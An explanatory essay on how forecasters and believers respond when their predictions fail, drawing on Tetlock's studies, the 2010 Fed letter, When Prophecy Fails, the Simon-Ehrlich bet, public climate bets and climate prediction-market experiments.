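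The claim that a predicted event is still coming gets weaker as time passes without it, at a rate given by Bayes' rule. Suppose one theory gives a 10% chance of civil war in any year and its rival gives 1%. Five peaceful years have a probability of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 under the first theory and 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95 under the second, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.62. An expert who was 80% sure of the first theory should still be 71% sure, and she can reasonably say that it is too early to tell. After thirty peaceful years the ratio is about 0.06, and her confidence should fall to 19%.

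The experts' continued confidence after a failed forecast therefore does not prove that they were stubborn. One failure may justify only a small loss of confidence, and an interviewer who arrives after the event cannot tell how large the loss should have been. An expert can always reply that the outcome was also quite likely under her theory, as the skeptic in the first section did when she raised her figure from 0.5 to 0.7.

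### Commitments made before the outcome

Tetlock prevented that reply in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which drew on almost twenty years of forecasts. Most of the experts had doctorates, and they averaged twelve years of experience. They typically divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. As a group, they did barely better than someone who gave each outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

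Style of thinking separated the better forecasters from the worse ones, but years of experience did not. Tetlock called the two styles hedgehogs and foxes, names he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere. Foxes, who forecast more accurately, know many small things, distrust grand theories and tolerate conflicting evidence.

In the book's fourth chapter, Tetlock asked whether experts change their minds as much as they should. Before an outcome was known, the experts estimated how likely it was if their own view was correct, how likely it was if a rival view was correct, and how sure they were of their own view. From these numbers, Bayes' rule gives the confidence they should have in their view after each possible outcome. Tetlock calls this commitment to update a reputational bet. The experts chose every number themselves, so they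 had no grounds to object that an outsider had set the standard.

For example, suppose an expert is 70% sure of her theory. She predicts that a certain outcome has a 20% chance if her theory is right and a 60% chance if the rival theory is. By doing so, she commits in advance to cutting her odds to a third if the outcome occurs, from 7:3 to 7:9, which would lower her confidence to about 44%.

According to Collins, foxes who were surprised by an outcome moved about 59% of the amount they had committed to, and hedgehogs moved about 19%. In the example, the fox would end at about 55% and the hedgehog at 65%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in a view that had just done badly.

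These figures are the best available measure of how people respond to their own failed predictions, because they compare each person's response with a standard that person had accepted. Even the foxes kept about two-fifths of the confidence they should have given up. Lilley and Wheaton found a similar pattern when survey respondents predicted how a statistic would affect them. In both cases, people overestimated how much evidence would change their views.

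Faulty memory helps explain this. Many experts later claimed to have given the actual outcomes higher probabilities than they had, and hedgehogs did so more than foxes. An expert who remembers her 20% forecast as 40% feels little surprise and sees little reason to reconsider.

Most experts had also left their rivals' views out of the original forecast. If the expert in the example allows for the 30% chance that she is wrong, she should put the probability of the outcome at 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 32%. Tetlock found that experts almost always gave odds close to what they would expect if their own view were true, here 20%. They were overconfident before the event and lowered their confidence too little after it.

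Some experts also said they had "made the right mistake", arguing that it is better to warn of a disaster that never comes than to miss one that does. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such priorities, but no adjustment closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. Other hedgehogs said that his questions covered too short a period and that long-term trends would prove them right. But hedgehogs came from every ideological camp and predicted contradictory long-term trends, so only a few of them could be right.

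The economist John Cochrane had a better objection, which Robin Hanson reports in *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011). Cochrane argued that nobody can do well at the unconditional forecasts Tetlock studied, but that hedgehogs are good at conditional ones, such as how output will change if the government passes a large stimulus. This may be true, and it matters for judging who is worth listening to, but it doesn't explain why hedgehogs didn't change their beliefs as much as they had said they should.

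Encouraging people to imagine other outcomes didn't solve the problem either. Tetlock had some experts split a question into many scenarios and give each a probability. On whether Canada would break up, the scenarios combined election results, referendum results and the state of the economy. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among the foxes. After the experts scaled their numbers so that they added up to 1, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. The exercise confused people who were already willing to consider alternatives and did little to help the others.

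Tetlock's experts had little to lose by admitting error, because they were answering a researcher's questions without risking public shame. Someone with a following has more to lose. On WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock said that hedgehogs usually belong to a political or theoretical movement whose members help them come up with excuses. He added that hedgehogs are overrepresented among the people who have made the most far-sighted predictions of the past fifty years. Bold forecasts occasionally succeed spectacularly, and a movement can keep citing those successes no matter how poor the forecaster's average record is.

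### The 2010 letter to the Federal Reserve

In November 2010, 23 economists, investors and writers made a conditional forecast like Cochrane's in an open letter to Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US Federal Reserve. The Fed planned to buy large quantities of bonds to push down interest rates, a policy known as quantitative easing. The signers urged him to stop, saying that the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation", could distort financial markets and would not increase employment.

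Four years after the letter warned of inflation, inflation was low and unemployment had fallen from 9.8% to 6.1%. Bloomberg News reporters interviewed nine of the signers for *Fed Critics Say '10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right* (2014), and everyone who commented stood by the letter. Their explanations resembled those Tetlock had collected from specialists in other subjects.

Several signers defended their prediction by pointing to timing. Geoffrey Wood, an economist in London, said that everything had "panned out", but that economists should be more cautious about timing because it is almost unpredictable. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, said that the clever forecaster never gives "a number and a date". He predicted, without giving a date, that core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, would rise above 2%. The Federal Reserve aims for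 2% inflation, so a small overshoot would hardly have debased the currency.

Others said that the inflation had already happened, but in asset prices. James Grant, who publishes a newsletter on interest rates, said there was plenty of it on Wall Street. The analyst Richard Bove said that most of the new money had never reached the wider economy and that the consumer price index missed the assets whose prices had risen. However, the letter had warned separately of distorted financial markets. High asset prices can support that warning, but it is a stretch to count them as the predicted inflation too.

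John Taylor, an economist at Stanford, and Peter Wallison of the American Enterprise Institute pointed to the unusually slow recovery. The Manhattan Institute's *We Were Right* makes the same case at length, noting that the labor force was 1.5 million jobs short of its December 2007 level and that food stamp enrollment had risen from 35 million to almost 48 million. This is the signers' most reasonable argument, since the letter did say that the policy would fail to promote employment. But a slow recovery alone cannot show whether the bond purchases failed, because the recovery might have been slower without them. The article also says the letter warned that devaluation and inflation "would follow" the purchases, which is stronger than the letter's word, "risk".

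The historian Niall Ferguson relied on that word. He referred Bloomberg to a post in which he had told readers to notice that the letter referred to a risk and gave no date. He had a point. Suppose the signers believed that the policy carried a 30% chance of high inflation within four years, and their opponents thought the chance was 5%. Four years of low inflation would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, so a signer who had been 80% sure of the theory should still have been 75% sure. But if the letter meant only that inflation was possible, it gave Bernanke much less reason to abandon the policy, and being "correct as stated", as the signer David Malpass described it, was a minor achievement.

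The author Amity Shlaes came close to arguing that hers was the right mistake to make because it erred on the side of caution. She said that inflation could still come, and that with inflation "you always want to be careful".

None of the people Bloomberg quoted said that events had changed their view of how monetary policy works, but the article does not show what the whole group thought. Of the 14 signers who were not interviewed, one had died the day before the article appeared. A spokeswoman said that the investor Seth Klarman stood by the letter, and the fund manager Paul Singer had recently told his investors that official figures missed substantial inflation. The other 11 declined to comment or could not be reached, and any who had changed their minds had a good reason to stay quiet. A critic writing for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* said that after more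 than seven years he still knew of no apology or change of mind among the signers.

High inflation did eventually arrive. American consumer prices rose by about 9% in the year to June 2022, after a pandemic, heavy government spending and another, larger round of bond purchases. People who gave an undated warning can count that as a success, but almost any outcome would fit a theory that allows inflation to arrive at any time over twelve years. Econbrowser's *From 2010, Some Economists on the Conduct of Large Scale Asset Purchases* reprinted the letter with the question of whether anyone had seen markedly faster inflation after the purchases the letter was about. The signers had never said what rate would count or by when, as people making a bet must, so the two sides had no agreed way to decide whether the letter was right.

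### The flying saucers that did not come

The signers of the letter stood by their views, but one of the best-known ideas in social psychology is that a failed prediction can make believers even more committed. The idea comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that extraterrestrials were sending her messages. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand.

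No saucer came, and in the early hours of December 21 Martin announced a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, the group had avoided publicity until then but afterwards telephoned the newspapers itself. The psychologists concluded that people who have invested heavily in a belief, and who have fellow believers around them, may respond to its failure by looking for converts. A year later Festinger made the case part of his theory of cognitive dissonance, the idea that people try to reduce the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

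Kelly (2025) disputes nearly all of this in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, using Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, which became available in early 2025 according to the history site Bunk. The researchers' notes show that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Martin and her chief followers, the physician Charles Laughead and his wife Lillian, had sent letters to editors, planned a book and pressed visiting teenagers to join. On December 18 Riecken himself wrote that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". If the group was already recruiting this actively, its calls to the press after the failure were not the sharp change that the theory needed.

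The notes also show that the researchers helped produce the events they reported. The group regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the failure he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation, walked out and told Laughead that he was losing his faith. Laughead, who had lost his job over the prophecy, answered with a speech that included "I can't afford to doubt." This was a frank statement of a motive for belief, but he made it to comfort a friend who was only pretending to waver. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone, and Martin wrote the message that called off the flood.

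Kelly finds that the belief then faded quickly. The group broke up within weeks. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Martin went on teaching for decades under another name, and the 24 volumes her followers compiled contain no defense of the prophecy or of the message that replaced it.

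Kelly calls this a recantation, which is partly right. Martin stopped defending the prophecy, but by saying that she had never quite expected the saucers, she also avoided admitting she had been wrong, much like the experts who misremembered their own probabilities. She and the Laugheads also continued to believe in extraterrestrials and psychic messages. Kelly argues that this doesn't count as belief surviving failure, because the failed prophecy had tested only the date and the rescue. That is a fair reply to Festinger, but it also means that their wider belief survived largely intact, as the specialists' theories had.

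Later studies of other groups mostly fail to support the 1956 account. In a 1962 study, members of a Pentecostal group did not turn to recruiting after their predicted disaster failed to arrive. A 1983 study found that a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm after its prediction failed, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed dates hurt recruitment. Some scholars of religion still hold that many groups survive failed prophecies. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that vanish. The scholar J. Gordon Melton had offered five cases of survival, but by Kelly's count two of those groups fell apart immediately, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to another.

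Kelly's case against the book is strong, but it does not refute the broader theory of cognitive dissonance, which many other experiments support. The Debrief's *When Prophecy Fails* quotes a response to Kelly along these lines. Kelly also says that the three psychologists knew their central claims were false, which is harder to prove than that the claims were wrong. A commenter on the forum thread *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* points out that, if Kelly is right about them, Festinger's team did what they had accused Martin's followers of doing, which was to persuade other people to believe a prediction after it had failed.

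## Public bets on resources and climate

The economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich agreed on a measure and a date for their bet. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich had warned that a growing population would outrun its supplies of food and raw materials. Simon thought that more people meant more inventors, who would find new supplies or substitutes for whatever ran short. He invited his opponents to choose any raw material whose price governments didn't control and any date more than a year away, and offered to bet that the price, adjusted for inflation, would be lower by then.

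### The five metals

Ehrlich rushed to accept "before other greedy people jump in", as Ridley recounts in *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026). He and his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on September 29, 1980, they bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the same metals cost more than $1,000 ten years later, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay him. The terms were generous to Ehrlich because prices can't fall below zero, so he could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

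Over the decade the world's population grew by more than 800 million, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation, tin and tungsten by more than half. The $1,000 basket fell to $423.93, and in October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for the difference, $576.07. He included no note, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Bet*.

Ehrlich said more to others. Meadows (1991), an environmental scientist who had herself warned of limits to growth, quoted him as saying that the bet "doesn't mean anything". He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and reports, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far. He still expected the metals to become more expensive but called that "a minor point", because he worried more about the planet's declining capacity to absorb human damage. Insisting that the event is still coming is one of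 the belief-system defenses Tetlock had heard from his experts. Ehrlich called prices a minor point after losing a bet on metals he had picked himself.

Ehrlich eventually changed one of his beliefs. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), a tribute by a friend of thirty years, says he admitted in private that he hadn't known enough economics in 1980 to appreciate how markets drive down commodity prices. The friend was defending him just after his death, but an admission of error would be an odd thing to invent in his defense. Ehrlich's wider outlook did not soften. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t* reports that in 2009 he said the most serious flaw in *The Population Bomb* may have been that it was "much too optimistic".

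### The rematch that never happened

After winning, Simon offered to bet again for $20,000, on any resource and any date. Ehrlich didn't accept. In 1995 he and the climatologist Stephen Schneider instead offered Simon $1,000 bets on each of 15 trends, which Econlib (2008) reprints. They predicted, among other things, that 2002 to 2004 would be warmer than 1992 to 1994, that the air would contain more carbon dioxide, and that there would be less cropland per person and fewer species.

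Simon refused, preferring direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, food prices and deaths from disease. He said the offer was as if he had predicted better athletic performances at the next Olympics and his opponents wanted to bet on the condition of the track.

Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak later scored both lists, according to Caplan's *Truth Serum* on Bet On It. Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 of their 15 bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. Simon would have won on almost all of his own indicators, and only skin cancer rates went against him. Life expectancy at birth, for example, rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004.

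Simon and Ehrlich had each offered bets that he could expect to win even if his opponent was largely right about the world. Simon had never denied that carbon dioxide was accumulating, so another decade of it would have been about as likely on his view as on Ehrlich's. Life expectancy was a fairer test of someone who had predicted mass famine, but it had been rising for decades, and Ehrlich could have accepted a further rise while still expecting a later collapse. Few of the proposed bets tested what the two men disagreed about, which was a good reason for both to refuse.

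In 1996 Simon bet David South, a forestry professor, $1,000 that the price of timber, adjusted for inflation, would fall over the next five years. He conceded early and paid in 1997 because he expected the price to stay above its 1996 level.

### How much of Simon's win was luck

Metal prices were near a peak in 1980, partly because an oil shock had raised the cost of the energy used in metal production. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) worked out who would have won if Simon and Ehrlich had made the same bet in other years. They tracked the inflation-adjusted price of an equal-dollar basket of the five metals over each of the 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them, with an average gain of 12.8%. The decade from 1980 was one of his 15 worst, and the one from 1998 was his best.

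The result is less decisive than it looks because the 99 periods overlap so heavily that they amount to about eleven separate decades, and the data end in a commodity boom. In an earlier analysis that Kiel and colleagues cite, Simon won five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins, as well as the century as a whole. A fair guess is that he had a 40% to 50% chance of winning in a decade picked at random. The choice of metals mattered less than the choice of decade. According to Sex, Drugs and Economics (2022), Emmett and Grabowski found in *Better lucky than good* that Ehrlich would also have lost with a more diversified basket.

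Someone who expected scarcity still had a reason to reconsider. Suppose the chance of higher prices by 1990 was 90% if scarcity was approaching, and 62%, the figure Kiel and colleagues found, if prices were only fluctuating as usual. The chance of lower prices was then 10% in the first case and 38% in the second, a likelihood ratio of about 0.26. After prices fell, a person who had been 80% sure that scarcity was coming should have been only 51% sure.

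Someone else might be undecided between Simon's theory, that ingenuity steadily lowers prices, and the same ordinary ups and downs. If Simon had a 60% chance of winning under his theory and a 38% chance under ordinary ups and downs, his win multiplied the odds in favor of his theory by 0.60/0.38, or about 1.6. That would raise this person's confidence in the theory from 50% to 61%. So Ehrlich should have lost a good deal of confidence, but Simon's admirers gained only a little evidence for their view. Simon seems to have understood this. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* says he always admitted that he could lose.

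Simon's admirers took more from the result than that. Kiel and colleagues write that the story appears in most environmental economics textbooks and in many opinion articles against environmental regulation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, gives an annual prize in Simon's name, a metal leaf whose veins contain the five metals from the bet (CEI, *Betting on the Future*). When Ehrlich died in March 2026, the bet appeared in hostile obituaries such as Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026).

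Ehrlich's allies remembered the bet differently. Rewilding Institute's *The Great Ehrlich-Simon Bet Myth* says that two of the metals rose in price and that Ehrlich's side lost $200. Two did rise before adjusting for inflation, but the bet was on inflation-adjusted prices, and Ehrlich's side paid nearly three times that amount. Legal Planet goes further and argues that Ehrlich won in many respects, largely based on the 15 bets that Simon never accepted.

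### Bets on a warming planet

Climate bets began around the time the metals bet ended. In the summer of 1990, the NASA climatologist James Hansen bet that at least one of 1990, 1991 and 1992 would be the hottest year on record by three separate measures. Hugh Ellsaesser, a climatologist who doubted the danger of greenhouse warming, took the other side for $100. Hansen won within six months and Ellsaesser paid. According to Meadows, Ellsaesser said "I think he lucked out" and added that the result hadn't changed his opinion. His response was partly reasonable, because one record year is weak evidence. Meadows thought that neither this bet nor Ehrlich's had changed any minds.

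Later bettors used longer averages, which left less to chance. In 2005 the British climate scientist James Annan bet $10,000 that 2012 to 2017 would be warmer on average than 1998 to 2003. His opponents were Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, solar physicists at a Russian institute. Both sides agreed to use US government temperature data, as DeSmog's *A 12-Year-Old Bet on Global Warming Is About to Pay Out* (2017) reports. Annan accepted a disadvantage, because the earlier period began with 1998, an unusually hot year.

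Annan clearly won the bet but was not paid. Waldman (2018) got no reply from either physicist when reporting *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost*. Annan said that Bashkirtsev had offered a new $100,000 bet over another eight years, which Annan declined because he doubted he would be paid. If the offer was sincere, Bashkirtsev had lost none of his confidence, but he risked little by offering $100,000 when he hadn't paid the $10,000. Annan has also lost a bet himself, that 2010 would set a temperature record.

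Pierre Gosselin, who runs the skeptical blog NoTricksZone, conceded a bet that he and his readers made in 2011. They had bet that the decade 2011 to 2020 would be no warmer than the one before. According to Daily Kos' *Losing Climate Bet Will Only Reinforce Pierre Gosselin's Denial* (2020), they pledged just over $5,000 to charity, against $14,080 from 11 people on the other side. The bettors used an average of two satellite records, one of them from scientists whom skeptics trusted.

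The new decade was warmer. Gosselin had proposed the bet after Rob Honeycutt remarked on his blog that skeptics never put money on their views. In *A Climate Bet Impossible to Lose*, Honeycutt (2021) checked whether the starting date had decided the outcome, as it largely had in Simon's bet. He compared every ten-year period in the satellite record with the ten years before it and never found the later one cooler.

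Gosselin paid, though many of his fellow bettors did not, according to RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists. He attributed the result to ocean cycles, which he had expected to bring cooling, and agreed to the same bet for the next decade. This time his side offered $100 and turned down a larger stake. The smaller stake suggests that he had become less confident, although his explanation had not changed.

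Losing a bet on one decade need not have changed his mind completely. Suppose he had been 90% sure of the ocean theory, and that it gave a 70% chance of a cooler decade while greenhouse warming gave 2%. A warmer decade was then 30% likely under the ocean theory and 98% likely under greenhouse warming, a likelihood ratio of about 0.31, so it should have lowered his confidence to 73%. Another warmer decade would lower it to 46%.

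At a conference of climate skeptics in Cambridge in 2011, the economist Chris Hope bet two attendees, Alan Rudge and Ian Plimer, £1,000 each. They would win if 2015 was at least 0.1°C cooler than 2008. It was 0.35°C warmer. Rudge, a British businessman, paid, but Hope could not reach Plimer, Vaidyanathan (2016) reports in *Betting on the climate to win cash*. According to DeSmog, Rudge admitted to feeling "a bit stupid" but said that he had misunderstood the terms. He drew a lesson about reading the terms of a bet on "unpredictable weather", but didn't say that he had learned anything about the climate.

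The other was Roger Cohen, a physicist and former Exxon manager, who in 2008 offered to bet anyone $5,000 that the Earth would be cooler in ten years. Richard Grossman, a retired doctor in Durango, Colorado, accepted. As a Quaker he was not supposed to gamble, so both men paid in advance into an account that would go to a local nature charity whoever won. Cohen conceded two years early, in 2015. In The Durango Herald's *‘We’ve all lost’ in bet about climate change, says Durango man*, he called his defeat a technicality because the temperature record they had agreed on no longer existed and its replacement showed too much warming for him to win. He then argued that extra carbon dioxide was good for plants and that the human contribution was small.

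Cohen's public and private views may never have matched. In *Global warming wager*, Grossman (2018) recalls asking Cohen his real view over lunch. Cohen said that perhaps a third of the warming was human-caused and that he had offered the bet to make people question the media. Losing ten years later hardly mattered for that purpose. His concession also failed to persuade at least one onlooker, whose letter to The Durango Herald dismissed both the original temperature record and the American government's figures as manipulated.

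### Opponents who would not bet

Annan had offered his bet to seven prominent skeptics before the Russians accepted. One was Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at MIT who had said that temperatures would fall over the next two decades. He would bet only at 50-to-1, with Annan paying $10,000 if it cooled and receiving $200 if it warmed. At those odds, Lindzen would have profited on average if the chance of cooling was above about 2%. RealClimate concludes that his views were well inside the scientific mainstream.

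Asking for 50-to-1 odds doesn't by itself show how likely Lindzen thought cooling was, since someone who put the chance at 30% would also like those odds and might ask for them as an opening offer. But that person should have been glad to settle for 10-to-1, and Annan says that Lindzen basically refused when he pursued the matter.

Others gave different reasons for not betting. Myron Ebell, a think-tank director who led Donald Trump's transition team for the Environmental Protection Agency, said he had no money to bet because he was not "a well-funded climate alarmist". The forecaster Joe Bastardi predicted in 2011 that the Earth would cool by 0.1 to 0.2°C in ten years, but he withdrew his offer to bet on it when someone accepted. Layzej's *What Happened to a Climate Change Denier's 10-Year Wager?* quotes him as saying that 35 years of forecasting were already on the line and "that is enough".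 He agreed to a smaller bet with Zeke Hausfather, a dinner for each year in which temperatures differed enough from the previous decade's average. By Hausfather's count, Bastardi owed five dinners by 2021.

People who accept mainstream climate science have declined bets too. In 2007 Scott Armstrong, an expert on forecasting methods, challenged Al Gore to a $10,000 bet that assuming no change in temperature would predict the next ten years better than the warming forecast of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Gore declined. RealClimate defended his decision, saying that Armstrong had overstated the forecast (0.3°C per decade, when the panel's figure was closer to 0.2°C) and used a scoring rule that magnified short-term noise. In 2018 Armstrong said Gore would have lost, while Daily Kos' *Al Gore would have WON global warming bet math says* claimed he would have won. RealClimate's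 scientists had themselves offered a bet to Noel Keenlyside and his colleagues, mainstream researchers whose model predicted temporary cooling, but Keenlyside's group declined.

### Why economists like bets, and what can go wrong

Caplan calls betting a truth serum. People can make claims without risking anything, but someone who bets *a* dollars to win *b* expects to profit only if she thinks her chance of winning exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). Both sides must also agree on the measure beforehand, so a loser who later says it was the wrong one looks silly. Caplan thinks that even the prospect of a bet improves people's claims. He cites Ehrlich, who became quite mild when he drew up his list of 15 trends, despite having written *The Population Bomb*. Annan similarly wanted to use bets to find out whether skeptics believed what they said.

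The threshold reveals a belief only if the bettor cares mainly about the money. A reader replying to Caplan on Bet On It argued that prestige matters far more in most public bets, and that Ehrlich, who had already lost once, would have lost less prestige from a second defeat than Simon. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder similarly writes, in an essay carried by REDEF, that people in her field want recognition more than riches. Her colleague Garrett Lisi won a $1,000 bet with Frank Wilczek over whether a particle collider would find evidence for a theory called supersymmetry, and she thinks the bet mainly served to announce Lisi's confidence.

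Attitudes to risk also affect which bets people make. Hope insured himself against losing his bets with Rudge and Plimer by making a second bet with Annan, which would pay him £3,333 if 2015 turned out cold and cost him £666 if it turned out warm. Because he was buying insurance, accepting those odds doesn't show that he thought the chance of cold was at least one in six.

Larger stakes would make the money matter more, but a person's wealth would then affect whether they accept the bet. *Peter Miller* describes an offer by Saar Wilf, who sold a company to PayPal for $169 million, to bet $100,000 on the conclusions of his analysis project, Rootclaim. For a rough comparison, suppose that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Wilf should then take an even bet of $100,000 if he is just over 50% sure. Someone with $150,000 in savings should refuse unless she is at least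 68% sure, so her refusal would be weak evidence of what she believes.

RealClimate points out that a bet can't separate sincere claims from bluster if the loser doesn't mean to pay. A neutral party can solve this by holding the money, as one did for Cohen's bet. Finding a question close enough to the dispute is harder. Global temperature was a good test of Gosselin's theory, which predicted cooling, but Cohen could lose his bet and still say that warming was mostly natural or that carbon dioxide was good for plants.

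### A promise without money

Anthony Watts, a former television weatherman who runs the climate-skeptic blog Watts Up With That, made a commitment closely tied to his main argument. His volunteers had photographed hundreds of American weather stations, many of them beside asphalt, buildings or air-conditioning units, and Watts argued that such sites exaggerated warming.

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, also doubted the temperature records. In 2010 he started the Berkeley Earth project to recalculate land temperatures from far more stations, using new statistical methods. One of its funders was a foundation set up by Charles Koch, an industrialist whose money had also supported groups opposed to climate policy. In March 2011 Watts wrote that he would accept whatever the project found, "even if it proves my premise wrong".

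That October Muller's team released draft papers showing that land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, much as earlier records had shown. Stations that Watts's volunteers had rated as poor had warmed no faster than the good ones. Watts didn't accept the result, objecting that the team had published before peer review and had analyzed sixty years of data when the volunteers' ratings were valid for only about the last thirty. He also said that skeptics had never disputed warming itself, only its size and cause. The objection about the sixty years was reasonable, since a photograph taken in 2008 is weak evidence of a station's condition in 1955. But before he knew the result, he had promised to accept it. In July 2012 he released his own draft paper, claiming that bad sites had roughly doubled the apparent American warming trend.

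The same weekend, in *The New York Times*, Muller described himself as a converted skeptic. He had concluded in 2011 that the warming was real, and he now believed humans were almost entirely responsible, because the rise in carbon dioxide matched the temperature record far better than solar activity did. He still thought many claims about hurricanes, droughts and other effects of warming were exaggerated or wrong.

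Muller may have changed his mind less than the word "converted" suggests. In 2003 he had already written that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would probably prove to be the greatest pollutant in human history. His doubts were mainly about the data, and he had designed the project to test them. He also had much less to lose than Watts, whose readers were mostly skeptics and whose best-known work was the survey of stations.

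## When skeptics make scored predictions themselves

Gosselin, Cohen and the other public bettors chose to bet, usually after years of arguing about the climate, so their reactions are a poor guide to how an ordinary skeptic would respond to losing. To find that out, researchers have to recruit people who have made no public commitment and randomly assign some of them to make predictions.

In *Participating in a climate prediction market increases concern about global warming*, Cerf, Matz and MacIver (2023) twice gave Americans money to bet on climate events over several weeks, and asked for their views on global warming before and after. They hoped betting would change minds where information had not, because bettors lose money when they are wrong. Caplan makes the same argument. The bets were anonymous, so a skeptic could act on a doubt without his friends finding out.

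### Believers against skeptics

In 2018, for their first study, Cerf and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and through a Reddit group for climate skeptics. They kept only those who gave a plain yes or no when asked whether global warming was happening. After a few exclusions, they had 70 believers and 73 skeptics. They randomly assigned about half of each camp to a betting group and gave each bettor $20. The others only filled in the two surveys.

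The market ran for nine weeks and matched people who disagreed. If one participant offered to bet 55 cents that an event would happen, the offer became a contract only when someone else bet 45 cents that it would not. For example, participants bet on whether the United States would have more than 15 floods on a certain date, or whether an index of human-caused warming would reach 1.14°C. Believers and skeptics won about equally often and earned similar amounts.

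Betting did not raise concern about climate change overall. On a seven-point scale, the bettors scored 0.005 points below the control group after adjustment for earlier answers (p = 0.976). The study was small, so this is weak evidence that betting has no effect. The published standard error of 0.015 doesn't fit the published p-value and is probably a misprint for about 0.15. If so, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 0.3.

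Bettors who won more became more concerned, with ten additional wins associated with a rise of about 0.07 points (p = 0.017). The accepted manuscript, *Participating in a climate prediction market can increase concern about global warming*, also reports that concern fell among unsuccessful bettors, but the published article leaves this out. Every contract had a winner and a loser, so these increases and decreases in concern would largely cancel out in the average.

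The link between winning and concern was about as strong among skeptics as among believers. This is strange because, while a believer who loses a bet on more floods has a slight reason to worry less, a skeptic who loses a bet against floods has a slight reason to worry more, yet the losing skeptics apparently worried less. The analysis counted wins regardless of which side a person took, so a skeptic who won by betting on a cool month counted the same as one who won by betting on a warm one.

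Wins were not randomly assigned either, so reading about methane and sea ice may have both helped people win bets and made them more worried. Winning is also pleasant, and Cerf and colleagues acknowledge that any pleasant experience might have had the same effect.

### Climate bets against sports bets

The second study, in August 2022, was much larger and had a better control group. Cerf and colleagues first excluded 615 people whose concern was already at or near the top of the scale and could hardly rise. The remaining 1,005 were members of the public with the most worried removed, not mainly skeptics. The researchers randomly assigned them to bet either on the climate or on sports and entertainment.

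Participants received $20 each, and for 35 days they got one new question a day. One was whether California would have more than 5,500 wildfires by August 8. They could abstain or bet between one cent and a dollar on "yes" or "no". The site showed them their earnings, the outcomes of their earlier bets, the source that would be used to settle the new question and, where possible, a graph of how the quantity had changed over time.

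The analysis covered the 664 people who placed at least 15 bets, staked at least $10 and completed the second survey. Climate bettors finished 0.12 points higher on concern than sports bettors, after adjustment for their earlier answers and backgrounds (p = 0.007). That is 0.08 standard deviations, equivalent to about one bettor in eight moving up one step on the seven-point scale. Their support for action against climate change was also 0.13 points higher, but that difference was not statistically significant without the adjustments (p = 0.069). The clearest effect was on knowledge, with climate bettors answering an average of 10.0 of 20 factual questions correctly and sports bettors 8.4.

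This time the researchers found no sign that the gain in concern depended on how much people had won. The outcomes of the bets are unlikely to have caused it, because the researchers had set the thresholds for the first questions so high that almost all of them resolved as a climate skeptic would have predicted. Participants noticed and leaned more toward the skeptical side in later bets, even as their concern about climate change grew.

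That drift could have been rational. One question was whether the carbon dioxide level would exceed 417.60 parts per million between August 5 and 9. The level dips every northern summer as plants grow, so a "no" on such a question is no evidence against global warming. But the accompanying graph showed the level climbing for a decade, so a bettor could lose the bet and still be struck by the trend.

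### What changed the bettors' minds

Taken at face value, the two studies suggest different mechanisms. In the 2018 study, participants lost money to whoever held the other side of the contract, often someone from the opposite camp, and their opinions seem to have shifted with their wins and losses. In the 2022 study, nobody had an opponent, and weeks of attention to fires, heat and carbon dioxide apparently mattered more than money won or lost. Cerf and colleagues chose the 2018 group for its polarized views and think this may explain part of the difference.

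The 2018 and 2022 results on earnings may differ less than they appear to. In 2018, each extra unit of earnings was associated with a 0.010-point rise in concern. The corresponding 2022 estimate, which compares climate bettors with sports bettors, was 0.009. If both figures are per dollar, the slopes are nearly the same, but the 2022 estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The better reason to doubt that winning drove the 2022 result is that concern rose even though the early outcomes favored the skeptics.

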